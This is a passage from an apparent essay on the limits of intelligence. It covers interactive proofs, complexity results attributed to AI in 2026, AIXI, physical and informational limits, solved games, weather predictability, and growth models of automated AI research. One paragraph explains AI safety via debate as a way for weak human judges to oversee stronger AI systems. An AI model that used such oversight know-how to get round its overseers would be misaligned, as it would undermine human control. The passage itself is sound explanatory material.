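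1. The prover sends a polynomial g in one variable, which should be the whole sum with the first variable left open.
2. The checker tests whether g(0) + g(1) = K, and rejects the proof if it does not.
3. The checker picks a random number r and asks the prover to show that the sum, with the first variable fixed at r, equals g(r).
4. They repeat this for each of the other 49 variables, until there is nothing left to add up and the checker can work out the last value alone.

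A prover who lied about K has to send a false g. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so at a random r the prover almost certainly has another false statement to defend. By the end, the lie conflicts with a number the checker can calculate. The checker does its arithmetic modulo a large prime to keep the numbers manageable.

Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised this method for counting problems, and Adi Shamir extended it to all of PSPACE in a paper published in 1992. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, mentions a proof by Yupan Liu, made with AI's help, that two messages are enough if the conversation can use quantum information.

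*AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems defend opposite answers while a human judge decides between them. At each turn a debater can attack one step of the other's case, so the dispute narrows to a smaller question of the same kind. A plan with 40 successive yes-or-no choices has about a trillion possible courses, but a debate follows only one, so the judge sees 40 moves. With perfect debaters, a judge limited to polynomial time can reach the right answer to any PSPACE question.

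Shamir's proof and the debate result both work recursively, replacing a claim with a smaller one in each round. In theory, this greatly extends what the checker can verify, but it doesn't make the prover or the debaters more capable. Shamir's prover must already be able to solve the PSPACE problem, and the debaters must play perfectly before a judge who gets the last step right. A group of ordinary agents contains no such prover. The theory is therefore more useful for a hierarchy in which weak supervisors oversee very strong subordinates than for one in which many weak agents try to become strong by combining.

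### The results of 2026

Before October 2026, many hardness results rested on an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. Under ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed number c above zero. A thousandfold increase in agents could then let them solve problems with only about 10/c more variables in the same time, whatever their method and however large the problem.

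AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October. Genewein and colleagues had these results in mind when they listed "candidate refutations" of ETH among the feats that may soon cost a few dollars. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, and which also counts the solutions. Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, gives the running time of OpenAI's version, which apart from a polynomial factor is

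2^O(n × log log n / √(log n))

The O stands for an unknown constant multiple. As n grows, the exponent becomes a smaller fraction of n, so each thousandfold increase in agents eventually adds more variables than the last. By late November, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) pointed to a simpler refutation.

OpenAI's result removes a supposed hard ceiling but doesn't change the practical limits of real computers. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses (the conditions in the list). That number has 39,457 digits, and no computer could store an input that large. Fortnow adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because rewriting a route as a 3-SAT problem adds too many variables.

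There is reason to be cautious about ceilings on intelligence that rest on conjecture. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow named a stronger form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) and the Unique Games Conjecture as assumptions that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove in the near future. Ten years later, AI had disproved the first and proved the second. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson describes lowering his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation of ETH, then raising it to 96% after a different result in November.

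That result concerns the permanent of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant but with every minus sign changed to a plus. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can find determinants in polynomial time, but in the 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the permanent of an n × n matrix. Theorists write this conjecture as VP ≠ VNP. Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of it on 23 November. Fortnow (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, explains that under Anthropic's bound, the number of operations grows at least as fast as 2^(k × (log n)^(4/3)), for some constant k.

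The bound is a hard ceiling because it counts every addition and multiplication, whichever agent performs it, so a hierarchy cannot avoid it by dividing the work. But the ceiling may be too high to matter in practice. If k were 1, with logarithms to base 2, the bound would not exceed n^3 until the matrix had more than 134 million rows. The best known methods take about 2^n steps, far more than the bound requires. The proof also covers only methods built from addition and multiplication. Fortnow warns that these may be much weaker than ordinary computation, and that the proof gives no technique for settling P versus NP.

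For other problems, the gap has closed completely. Aaronson reports that OpenAI found the exact exponent for multiplying two n × n matrices, an operation that takes up much of AI systems' computing power. The number of steps grows roughly as n^(9/4), compared with about n^3 for the method taught in schools, and no algorithm can have a lower exponent. With the best exponent, a thousandfold increase in computation allows matrices about 21 times larger, compared with 10 times for the school method. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, using ideas from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached the limit on another old problem, finding the network with the lowest total weight that connects a set of points. Their algorithm takes time proportional to the length of the input. No intelligence could improve on that by more than a constant factor, since any method has to read the input.

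Other apparent ceilings have come from the known methods rather than the task, and a better method can move them a long way. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by one of its models, for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers had based codes on the assumption that lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers. The new algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2^n. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that it does not break the current US standards, but the panel expects the attack to improve. Nobody had shown these lattice problems to be NP-hard, so the algorithm does not weaken the case for P ≠ NP.

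Quantum computers will not remove every such limit. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) describes an AI proof that rules out large quantum speed-ups for yes-or-no questions about enormous collections of random bits.

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026. Aaronson and Fortnow believe that P ≠ NP, but they disagree about how near a proof is. Aaronson now feels that one is "not far". Aaronson was especially shocked by the matrix result because it includes a proof that no algorithm can reach n^2, and had never expected such a proof to be much easier than one of P ≠ NP. Fortnow does not expect to live to see a proof by people or machines. A proof would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every possible neural network, and Fortnow sees no good way to begin. Fortnow compares setting language models to work on it to getting many cavemen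 to cooperate on a trip to the Moon. A reader replied that AI may soon do centuries of mathematics in months, and that proofs about every possible arrangement of spheres must once have looked just as hopeless.

A proof that P ≠ NP would change the argument about intelligence less than one might expect, because people on both sides already assume it. Fortnow notes that the formal answer can differ from the practical one, since P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and even if P ≠ NP, programs could still work well on all the problems people care about.

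## Limits set by physics, information and chance

A computer with unlimited time and memory could solve every problem in NP by exhaustive search, but it would still need evidence to learn what kind of world it was in. Marcus Hutter's theory of universal artificial intelligence describes the best possible agent for the case where evidence, not computation, is the only constraint.

### The best possible agent

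Hutter's agent, AIXI, acts in a world it does not know. At each step it takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward. It chooses its actions as follows:

1. AIXI starts with every environment that a computer program could simulate, and treats each as a hypothesis about the world.
2. It gives each environment a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. If one environment needs ten more bits than another, it starts with 1/1,024 of the weight.
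3. After each observation it updates the weights by Bayes's rule, so environments that predicted something else lose weight.
4. It works out how much reward each possible plan would earn on average across the weighted environments, and takes the first action of the best plan.

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence uses the same weights. An agent's score is

Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, and V(μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. AIXI has the highest possible score because it picks its actions to maximise this sum.

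Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is therefore best on average, but not in every environment. Suppose one of two doors hides a prize and the other hides a trap, and there is no way to tell which is which. If AIXI goes right, an agent that always goes left will beat it in half of these worlds. AIXI also cannot rescue a lost position. If it had only a king left in chess, a careful opponent with a king and queen would nearly always checkmate it.

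AIXI also has to gather evidence. If a safe has a random 20-bit code and shows only whether a guess is right, there are 1,048,576 possible codes, and any agent will need about 524,000 guesses on average. AIXI explores when the expected benefit of the information exceeds the reward lost by exploring, and stops once its uncertainty is low enough. Its prediction method makes the fewest mistakes on average over all computable environments, but it still makes some, and it can make more in a more complicated world.

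No computer can run AIXI, because running it would require determining what every program eventually does. Some programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can identify all of them. Computable approximations improve with more computing power, but brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources to improve steadily. AIXI also considers only computable worlds. A world that contains another AIXI is not computable, so AIXI cannot reason correctly about its equals, which matters for groups of agents. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 extension of the theory that allows for other universal agents.

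The top of this scale also depends on the choice of programming language, and nobody has a neutral way to make that choice. Bennett (2023) stresses in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* that a program's length depends on the language. Changing the language adds at most a fixed number of mistakes for an agent that only predicts, but it can be disastrous for an agent that acts. A badly chosen language might give most of the weight to worlds where any departure from routine brings permanent ruin. AIXI would then stick to its routine and never find out that it was wrong. Bennett quotes an earlier paper's conclusion that this dependence on language "undermines all existing optimality properties for AIXI".

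Bennett proposes a different upper bound, an ideal learner that picks the least specific rule fitting the examples so far. This choice is optimal if all tasks are equally likely, and only for a given body or machine. Bennett adds that more intelligence is sometimes useless, since it would probably not make people better drivers and cannot help them find meaning in random noise.

### No free lunch

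If an agent gives every possible world equal weight, intelligence brings it no advantage. David Wolpert and William Macready proved this for search problems in 1997. Their "no-free-lunch" theorems show that all search methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight on each. Wolpert had already proved similar results for learning.

Suppose, for example, that a rule assigns yes or no to each of eight inputs. There are 256 such rules. Once an agent has seen seven of the answers, only two rules are still possible, and one assigns yes to the remaining input while the other assigns no. If all 256 rules were equally likely at the start, no agent could predict the last answer better than by tossing a coin, even if the first seven were all yes.

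A hierarchy of agents is also a method, so the theorems apply to it too, and a million agents would do no better than one if the world's rules were picked at random, with every possible rule equally likely. Most possible rules over a large set of inputs have no pattern, but our world does have patterns. Neighbouring towns have similar weather, and the same physics applies to bridges from one day to the next. An agent that expects such patterns can beat one that doesn't at nearly everything people care about. The theorems show that a successful agent has to rely on assumptions about its world, but they don't limit how successful it can be in ours.

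### Energy, speed and distance

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, which could in principle erase 7 × 10^21 bits a second. An Nvidia H100, a chip that many AI developers use, consumes about 250 million times Landauer's one-bit minimum on each 16-bit operation at full power. Each operation erases many bits, so the real margin is smaller, but still large. A computer that erased nothing could avoid the bound, but it would have to store or undo all its intermediate results.

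Energy also limits speed. Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a system with energy E can carry out at most 2E/(πħ) operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If a one-kilogram computer could use all the energy in its mass, it would reach 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. It would also be as hot as a thermonuclear explosion, so the figure doesn't predict what anyone will build. This limit is far above the brain's speed, but an exhaustive search on such a machine could still handle only 168 yes-or-no variables in a second, or 193 in a year.

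Dividing the work among agents does not raise either bound, because both depend on the total energy. Suppose each agent needs 20 watts, as a brain does, and each level of a hierarchy multiplies the number of agents by ten. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, which could power 25 levels but not 26.

Distance makes it hard for a large system to work as one mind. The larger a computer is, the longer signals take to cross it, as Raye points out in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so a signal needs at least 1.5 milliseconds to cross a 15-centimetre brain. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time, so a machine could be that wide and have no more delay than a brain. But if its parts worked a million times faster than neurons, the delay would have to be a million times shorter to stay the same relative to their speed,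 and the machine could be only 45 centimetres wide.

When a decision has a deadline, the speed of light sets an absolute limit on which parts of a machine can contribute to it. If one part has to decide something within a microsecond, it can get answers only from parts within 150 metres, because the signal has to travel there and back. A machine ten times as wide has room for a thousand times as many components, but those more than 150 metres away still can't help with that decision.

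Delay therefore favours splitting a very large system into semi-independent parts. Two computers on opposite sides of the Earth, joined by 20,000 kilometres of optical fibre, need about a fifth of a second to exchange a question and an answer. A processor that takes a billion steps a second could take 200 million steps in that time. It makes more sense for each computer to work on its own part of the problem and send its conclusions occasionally. A planet-sized mind might thus be organised much like a group of agents, even if its designers had meant to build a single agent. Adding agents would not remove the delay, and would increase it if they took up more space.

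### What brains show about size

Animal brains face the same problem on a much smaller scale. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, an elephant's brain is five million times as large as a honeybee's, and signals take more than 100 times as long to cross it. Size alone brings little benefit. A cow is no smarter than a mouse, though its brain is well over 100 times as large.

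In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons that lie further apart, so the fibres between them must be longer. Thicker fibres carry signals faster, but doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use and speeds up its signals by only about 40%. Wiring also takes up a larger share of larger brains, leaving proportionally less room for the cell bodies that do the computing. Larger brains also have a greater number of specialised areas. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi explains these as a way to save wiring, because neurons with similar jobs can form tightly connected modules with few long links between them. If so, having many modules is a consequence of size and doesn't show that an animal is clever.

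The few long links seem to matter a lot. In 2009, Martijn van den Heuvel's team found that people with shorter paths between brain areas had higher IQs. Edward Bullmore's team found in the same year that, among 29 people, those whose brain areas communicated most directly and quickly had the best working memory. These are correlations, and 29 people is a small sample, but Bullmore concluded that a brain cannot minimise its wiring without losing intelligence. A hierarchy of agents involves a similar trade-off, since it reduces communication by cutting links between groups.

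Design can matter more than size. Primate neurons hardly grow as the brain does, so doubling the mass of a primate brain roughly doubles its number of neurons, while doubling the mass of a rodent brain adds only 60%. A rodent brain with 100 billion neurons would weigh 45 kilograms. Shrinking the parts of a neuron makes its signals noisier. The channels that trigger a nerve impulse sometimes open by accident, and a very thin fibre has so few channels that one accidental opening can set off a false signal. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin calculates that the thinnest fibres in the brain already misfire about six times a second, and that slightly thinner ones would misfire more than 100 times a second. Laughlin expects diminishing returns from investing in bigger or better brains, but doubts there is a hard limit.

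Many of the constraints on brains do not apply to machines. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and the brain uses 20% of an adult's resting energy and about 65% of a newborn's. A machine can fill a building and draw on a power station, and signals in optical fibre travel some two million times faster than in the fastest nerves. The size of the human brain is therefore very weak evidence about the limits of machine intelligence. Machines still face trade-offs between wiring, delay, energy and noise, and transistors also become unreliable as they shrink. But engineers, unlike evolution, can start again with a new technology instead of modifying existing parts.

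### Games at or near their ceiling

For a few tasks, such as checkers (draughts), people know exactly where the ceiling is. Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta kept dozens of computers working on the game almost continuously from 1989. *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) announced that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, but according to History of Information, the proof took only 10^14 calculations, or one for every five million positions. The team built a database of 39 trillion endgame positions, then showed that every opening leads to a draw in the database unless a player makes a mistake.

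This makes checkers "weakly solved", meaning the result from the starting position is known. In a strongly solved game, the result is known for every position that can arise. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) counts Othello as weakly solved since 2023, and chess and Go as unsolved.

Checkers is a draw with perfect play, so no superintelligence or team of superintelligences could beat a perfect checkers program. Greater intelligence may still help against weaker opponents. Several moves often preserve the draw, and a player who understood human mistakes could choose the one most likely to cause an error.

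Programs can beat every human at Go without a proof of the best play, which is much harder to obtain. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) presents a program that solves small boards under a rule against repeating any earlier position. The proofs grow about tenfold for every two or three points added to the board, and a 6×6 board is still out of reach. If each new level of a hierarchy had ten times as many agents and they divided the work perfectly, it would add only two or three points to the largest board they could solve. The full board has 325 more points than a 6×6 one, so on this trend solving it would take more than 100 further levels, far beyond the 25 that the Sun could power.

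The best chess programs may already be close to perfect play. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026) puts the share of draws at up to about 65–75% among elite humans and 95% among top programs. In *Stockfish plays practically perfect chess from 120 + 1.2*, the hobbyist Jouni Uski ran 100-game matches between two versions of the program Stockfish. They drew 98% of the games when each had a minute plus a little extra per move, and all of the games when given twice as long.

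These draws are suggestive, but two versions of one program probably share blind spots, and a perfect player might find wins that both miss. A run of 100 draws could also occur if about one game in 35 were decisive. Programs still win games when the organisers choose the openings. *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) gives a draw rate of only 47% for the final of a leading computer championship, where the programs had almost no control over the openings. But an opening can give one side a winning position, so these wins do not show that the normal starting position is winnable.

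Chess programs run out of room to improve because a game has only three outcomes and the best available one may be a draw. Other fields may leave far more room, so results in chess cannot establish that intelligence as a whole approaches an asymptote, a level that it gets ever closer to but never passes.

### How far ahead anyone can predict the weather

Weather forecasting has no set of rules from which someone could calculate its ceiling. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in measuring today's weather grow into large errors later. Suppose errors double every day. Cutting the starting error to a tenth would then extend the forecast by 3.3 days, and each further tenfold cut would add another 3.3. These cuts would require increasingly accurate instruments, but there would be no hard ceiling.

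The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the real atmosphere is harder to predict. Errors in small features such as clouds grow faster than errors in large ones such as storms, and then spread to the larger ones. Measuring smaller and smaller features therefore extends forecasts by less and less. The gains add up to a limited total, like the terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, however good the instruments become. According to Selz and Craig's *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tiny errors scramble the pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours, spread outwards, and make even the largest weather patterns unpredictable after about two weeks.

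The two-week figure predates Lorenz's argument. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to a 1966 report on an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. Later estimates have stayed fairly close to it. Research from 2019, described in Lab Manager's *Predictability Limit*, found that daily forecasts were reliable up to nine or ten days ahead and that new technology might add four or five more. In other simulations, the limit was 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

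Vonich and Hakim got much further using GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. They ran a forecast from the recorded weather on a date in 2020 and compared it with what had happened. They then worked backwards through the model to find small changes to the starting conditions that would have reduced the error, and repeated this many times. For 732 starting times, the adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. In 61 longer runs, forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33 days.

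Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments required knowing the following month's weather. The method could alter more than ten million starting numbers, and some of the changes probably made up for faults in GraphCast rather than correcting errors in the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted conditions to a different model, Pangu-Weather, its four-day error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Adding the average adjustment to ordinary starting conditions reduced GraphCast's error by only 1–2% over 30 days, so most of the benefit came from changes specific to each date.

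Vonich and Hakim argue that the result is still evidence about the real atmosphere, because the method worked every time, further tuning could not reduce the error below a certain level, and the adjustments on average strengthened tropical circulation in a physically plausible way. If some starting conditions lead to accurate forecasts a month ahead, errors in small features may affect large patterns less than Lorenz thought.

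Selz and Craig give a reason to doubt that machine-learning models can settle this. They ran several models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, from starting conditions that differed by a thousandth of today's measurement uncertainty. None reproduced the butterfly effect realistically. In some, the tiny differences did not grow quickly, as though the atmosphere were more predictable than it is. In others, they grew because of numerical noise, which sometimes disappeared on a different type of processor. Machine-learning models also have trouble with long forecasts. In *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) ran eight models for a simulated year and sorted their failures into three kinds, including forecasts whose values grew without limit and forecasts that stopped reproducing the seasons.

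But Selz and Craig's reference is a simulation, tested from a single starting date, whereas Vonich and Hakim compared their forecasts with records of the real weather. Two weeks therefore looks less like a proven hard limit than it once did, at least for large-scale patterns. It is still close to a practical limit, since nobody knows how to find the right starting conditions in advance.

Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?* reports the highest estimate, which comes from Zoltan Toth and Wei Zhang. Sunlight arrives with random quantum variations that no instrument could predict, and these gradually destroy the information in the atmosphere. Toth and Zhang argue that nothing predictable is left once sunlight has replaced all the atmosphere's energy, which they calculate takes 129 days, give or take seven. They offer this as an upper limit, and forecasters may not be able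 to get near it.

Adding forecasters who use the same measurements would not overcome any of these limits. Combining forecasts helps up to a point because random errors partly cancel, and averages of many model runs keep some skill for about 23 days. To do better than that, a group would need better models or better measurements of the atmosphere.

### Scarce evidence

Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems, argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that more computing power greatly helps with well-structured problems such as proving theorems, writing code and playing chess. Most decisions, however, concern people, markets, ecosystems and other systems whose future, like the weather, is uncertain. Extra reasoning about these systems soon brings diminishing returns because reliable information is scarce. For example, crime statistics may show roughly where and when crime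 is likely, but no system could predict which person will commit which crime at which moment, because nobody has the data on people's moment-to-moment feelings and circumstances.

Heylighen also argues that language models advanced quickly because they could absorb knowledge that people had spent millennia collecting. Now that they have absorbed most of it, further training on the same material should yield less. New knowledge has to come from contact with the world through people, robots, satellites and laboratory instruments, so an AI system that only rewrites its own code would not gain any. Heylighen therefore expects intelligence to grow mainly through networks of humans and machines.

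The argument is convincing where the missing information does not exist in any record. It is weaker where people already have the data but have not worked out what follows from them. AI systems proved Valiant's conjecture about the permanent of a matrix without new measurements. Even in forecasting, people had not extracted all the useful information from existing records. Pangu-Weather learned from records of past weather and slightly outperformed the leading conventional model, according to Selz and Craig.

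Better reasoning can also get more information from each experiment. Suppose one chemical out of a million causes an illness, and a test can show whether a mixture contains it. Testing the chemicals one by one would take about half a million tests on average. A cleverer scientist would test half of the remaining candidates each time and find the chemical in 20 tests. But no scientist, however intelligent, could guarantee an answer in fewer than 20, because a yes-or-no result can't be guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities.

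More agents help here only if they bring more laboratories. Twenty laboratories could number the chemicals in binary, and each could test a mixture of the chemicals whose numbers have a 1 in a different place. Together, the results would give the number of the harmful chemical in the time it takes to run one test. Some evidence also takes a fixed time to appear. Genewein and colleagues note that experiments run in real time unless someone can simulate them accurately enough. A thousand laboratories could test a thousand drugs at once, but finding out whether a drug is safe after five years of use would still take five years if nobody could simulate the body well enough to tell.

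## Mathematical models of diminishing returns

Economists use equations to describe how discoveries become harder to make as a field advances, and researchers now apply them to AI systems that help build better AI systems. The equations show when this feedback accelerates progress, when progress slows anyway, and how far extra agents can shift the boundary between the two.

### From slow growth to a singularity

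Let A be some measure of an AI system's capability. The simplest model makes the speed of progress depend on A itself:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A grows, k is a constant, and r determines how much a more capable system speeds up progress. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate, and A grows exponentially, like savings at compound interest. If r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the rate, so growth is slower than exponential. If r is above 1, A follows a hyperbola and reaches infinity at a finite time, called a singularity.

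Suppose k is 1, time is in years and A starts at 1, so growth begins at the same speed in every case. The table shows how many years A takes to grow by various factors.

| r | 10-fold | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 49.5 | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| 0 | 9 | 99 | 999 |
| 1/2 | 4.3 | 18 | 61 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

A eventually passes every level even when r is −1, so the table shows no hard ceiling. But Ord points out that this results from using a power of A, and that other equations can easily stop growth. Even if growth never stops, half a million years is too long for most projects to wait.

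### Two brakes on research

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a more detailed equation for the growth of technology:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

In this version, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive they are. The exponent λ, usually at most 1, accounts for "stepping on toes", which means that researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41%. The exponent β accounts for "fishing out", the tendency to find the easiest ideas first. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, a hundredfold advance in technology cuts its percentage growth rate to a tenth.

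When β is above zero, the exponent on A is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential if the number of researchers is fixed. Jones attributed the steady exponential growth of modern economies to exponential growth in the number of researchers.

AI could supply such growth much faster. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, consider AI systems that can do research as well as people. In the version that Ord sets out, A is the efficiency of the software and C is the computing power available for research. The amount of AI labour is then

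L = CA

If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting CA in place of L in Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this reduces to the simple equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is explosive when λ > β, because the extra researchers more than make up for the increasing difficulty of the work.

If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, then r is 1.25, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 16% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take 5.2 years and make the software 1,024 times as efficient, and the singularity comes after 6.3 years. If β is 0.75 instead, then r is 0.75, each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before, and ten doublings take nearly 25 years.

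Ord calls this a labour explosion because the model multiplies the number of researchers without making any of them more intelligent. The model may understate what would happen, since AI systems could also work on raising their own intelligence. Its results depend heavily on how much a growing number of equally able agents can achieve together.

### What more agents can change

In the model, λ determines how much adding agents speeds up progress. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many agents make progress ten times as fast. In a hierarchy where each level has ten times as many agents as the one above, each added level would multiply the speed by about 3.2 if λ is 0.5 and by about 7.9 if λ is 0.9.

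Better organisation could raise λ by reducing duplicated work, but would not make the remaining ideas easier to find. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that fishing-out is a feature of problems rather than of agents, so AI researchers will face it as people do. In the example where β is 0.75, increasing λ from 0.5 to 1 would still raise r from 0.75 to 1.25, so better organisation alone could turn slowing growth into an explosion.

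Estimates suggest that λ is well below 1. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a review of many earlier studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort. Those studies concern human research, and λ may also depend on how quickly the effort grows. If a field doubles in size in a month rather than over 20 years, its new members may not have time to find separate work.

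A constant λ also implausibly implies that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, implement and test improvements, probably several times over. Some steps in AI experiments must also wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can find different things to do and learn from one another's results.

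Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the model, meaning whatever allows more researchers to work usefully at once, such as accurate simulators or software for running teams of AI agents. If this technology improves as fast as the number of researchers grows, Jones's equation still holds. If it improves more slowly but still faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

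New copies of an AI agent can start with the same knowledge and share their records without years of training, so Trammell thinks switching from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together. But today's copies also share their biases, so a hundred copies of an AI as clever as Einstein might make slower progress in quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did. Trammell still expects automated research to produce an explosion, but says hardly anyone has studied how quickly parallelization technology improves.

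### Evidence that ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence about β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compares progress in several fields with the research effort behind it. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chip density still grew by about 35% a year because the number of researchers rose so much.

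An earlier version of the paper, by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), covers the US economy as a whole. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold while productivity growth has slowed somewhat, so growth per researcher has fallen 41-fold. At that pace, the country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate. This is strong evidence of diminishing returns but not of a hard ceiling. Bloom and colleagues count an idea as a fixed percentage improvement, and say that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

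They estimate β at 0.2 for chips, 3.4 for the whole economy, and between 2.5 and 7.2 for crops on most of their measures. The figure for chips is low, despite an 18-fold fall in research productivity, because research effort rose by only about 7% a year while chip density rose by 35%, and 7 divided by 35 is 0.2. Research productivity fell so far because the world put so much effort into chips, not because ideas for better chips ran out unusually fast.

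These estimates assume λ is 1. Bloom and colleagues chose this value partly because their measure of effort already gives less weight to lower-paid researchers, and partly because nobody agrees on a better value. The choice does not affect whether r is above 1. When growth is steady, the ratio λ/β equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of the research effort, and r is above 1 whenever this ratio is above 1. The ratio is about 5 for chips and about 0.3 for the whole economy. If AI software resembles chips, automating its research could produce explosive growth, but if it resembles the whole economy, growth would slow.

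The ratio is difficult to find for AI software because, as Erdil and colleagues explain, researchers often do not know which inputs to count. Progress in chess programs, for instance, might depend on the few people who write the leading programs, on everyone who works on game-playing programs, or on the computing power available for experiments. In a new field, the number of leading specialists can grow much faster than the wider group, so counting only the specialists gives a very different ratio. In many cases, no measure of research effort explains the data significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. Nobody believes that assumption, so the result mainly shows that the data can establish very little.

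### Faster than exponential, but finite

In the simple equation, growth goes straight from exponential to singular as r passes 1. Ord shows that other equations allow something in between. One example is

dA/dt = A × log A

The equation dA/dt = A log A could describe A researchers who each contribute in proportion to log A, because they benefit a little from one another's work. The percentage growth rate is log A, which keeps rising, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But A never reaches infinity on a finite date, so the equation has no singularity. An equation has a singularity if the times A takes to climb each small step from its starting level to infinity add up to a finite total, and here the total is infinite.

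Such equations are a narrow class, but growth without a singularity becomes much more likely once the model includes the time each improvement takes. An AI system cannot design and train its successor instantly. Ord calls the time for one round of improvement the generation time, and proves that growth has a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
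2. The gains in A add up without bound.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets both conditions. Suppose that AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

If the rounds took 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time would grow without limit even though each round was shorter than the last. There would then be no singularity, even if every round multiplied A by 2^A. But if the rounds shortened slightly faster, with the nth taking 1/n^1.01 years, a gain of only 1/n in the nth round would be enough to produce a singularity.

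Ord doubts that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a new generation of chip-making machines takes decades, and improving the main stage of an AI model's training takes months. An agent can rewrite the software around its model in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes it capable, so the gains would probably run out quickly. If generation time reaches a minimum and each round raises A by a fixed percentage, growth eventually becomes exponential.

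Growth also stops altogether if the equation contains a damping term, g(A), that starts very small and eventually catches up with the term driving growth:

dA/dt = f(A) − g(A)

A levels off where f(A) equals g(A). In a hierarchy of agents, coordination overhead could act as a damping term if it grew faster than the benefit of adding members.

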